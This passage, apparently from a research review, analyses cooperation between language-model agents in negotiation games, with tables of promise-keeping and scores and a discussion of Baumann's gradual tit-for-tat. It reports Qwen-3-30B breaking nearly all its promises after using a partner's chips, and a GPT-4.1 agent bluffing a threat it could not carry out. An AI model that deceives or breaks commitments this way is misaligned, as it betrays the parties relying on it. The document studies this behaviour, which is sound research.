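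Another refusal was based on a mistake. On a mutually dependent board, a copy of GPT-4.1 playing Blue threatened to take a longer route to the goal alone. Blue could not reach the goal alone on such a board, by definition, so it would have scored nothing if it had carried out the threat. Red, also a copy of GPT-4.1, believed Blue's claim and offered an extra chip, and the two eventually signed a contract. The instructions had listed each player's best route and the chips it required, so Blue had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

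Games between different models on mutually dependent boards provide the clearest evidence of how a model treats an unreliable partner. The table lists the first mover's figures before the second mover's.

| First and second mover | Promises kept | Scores without a contract | Scores with a contract for squares in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 78% and 100% | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
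| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 100% and 70% | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 27% and 0% | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 6% and 79% | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |

Haiku kept every promise to a partner that broke between a fifth and a third of its own, and it finished about 8 points behind. When Qwen moved first against GPT-4.1, it used GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal, then stopped cooperating. Qwen kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43 and averaged 3.2 points. The GPT-4 of 2023 never forgave a single defection, but GPT-4.1 kept helping a partner that almost never helped in return. The games differ too much to compare directly, but neither response both protected the agent and preserved cooperation.

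When Qwen moved second, it rejected offers that would have helped it and averaged 8 points. It refused out of poor judgment, since its instructions told it to maximise its own score. Qwen also broke its promises when it could. A binding contract prevented this and raised both Qwen's and GPT-4.1's scores, whichever model moved first.

### Proportionate responses and partial cooperation

Before most of these experiments, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) proposed a middle course between permanent retaliation and unlimited patience. It advised agents to avoid grim trigger, punish defection proportionately, and accept partial cooperation when they cannot get more.

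His own proposal, gradual tit-for-tat, gives each agent a degree of cooperativeness, α, between 0 and 1. The agent maximises its own payoff plus α times its partner's payoff. It estimates how much weight the partner gives to the agent's payoff, either from the partner's actions or from the rewards the agent has been receiving, and sets α to match. It may add a small amount to α to give the partner the benefit of the doubt.

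Partial cooperation of this kind can secure most of the available gains. Suppose two agents can each do the other five favours. Each favour gives the recipient 10 points, and the agent doing the five favours loses 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points respectively. An agent does a favour if 10α is greater than the points it would lose.

| α of both agents | Favours each does | Gain of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
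| 0.2 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 21 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 |

When α is 0.6, the agents get 84% of the benefit of full cooperation, because the favours they leave out are the least worthwhile. In the prisoner's dilemma of the four-round case, the same rule doesn't allow partial cooperation. Cooperating always takes 2 from the agent and gives 3 to its partner, so the agent always cooperates if α is above two thirds and otherwise always defects.

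Baumann did not test gradual tit-for-tat experimentally. One weakness is that cooperation will shrink if agents underestimate how cooperative the others are, as it does among people who give slightly less than others do. Giving each other the benefit of the doubt is meant to prevent this. Another weakness is that the method assumes the agents agree on what would be fair. An agent that judged its partner by a different standard could mistake a sincere disagreement for a lack of cooperation and reduce α, and its partner would then do the same. Checking first for a disagreement over norms, as Stastny and colleagues' agents do, would reduce this danger.

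The case for a proportionate response is easy to test with the payoffs from Akata and colleagues. Suppose an agent opens a ten-round game by cooperating and its partner defects. The table gives the agent's total score for three responses.

| Agent's response | Partner then always cooperates | Partner then plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cooperates again | 90 | 50 | 45 |
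| Copies the partner's last move | 74 | 50 | 45 |
| Overlooks the first defection, then copies | 72 | 72 | 40 |

GPT-4's response is best in the first column, the case Akata and colleagues tested. Against a partner that reciprocates, overlooking one defection earns 22 points more than never cooperating again (grim trigger). Against a refuser, it earns only 5 fewer. If the partner must be one of these two types, overlooking the first defection has the higher expected score when the chance of a reciprocating partner is above about one in five. Strict tit-for-tat does no better than grim trigger in the second column, because the two players take turns retaliating.

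The advice has to include when the agent should stop giving. GPT-4.1 lost a lot to Qwen because it kept giving chips after Qwen had broken many promises. An agent that gave fewer chips as its partner broke promises would have lost less. It still would not have reached the goal on a board where it needed Qwen's chips, a problem that only a binding contract solved.

Partial cooperation is also less useful when a project succeeds or fails as a whole. A player that needs two chips and receives one still scores nothing, and the plain-language contracts did harm because models settled for about two thirds of the help they needed. In games like this, an agent that accepts a partial agreement should work out what it still needs and keep bargaining for it.
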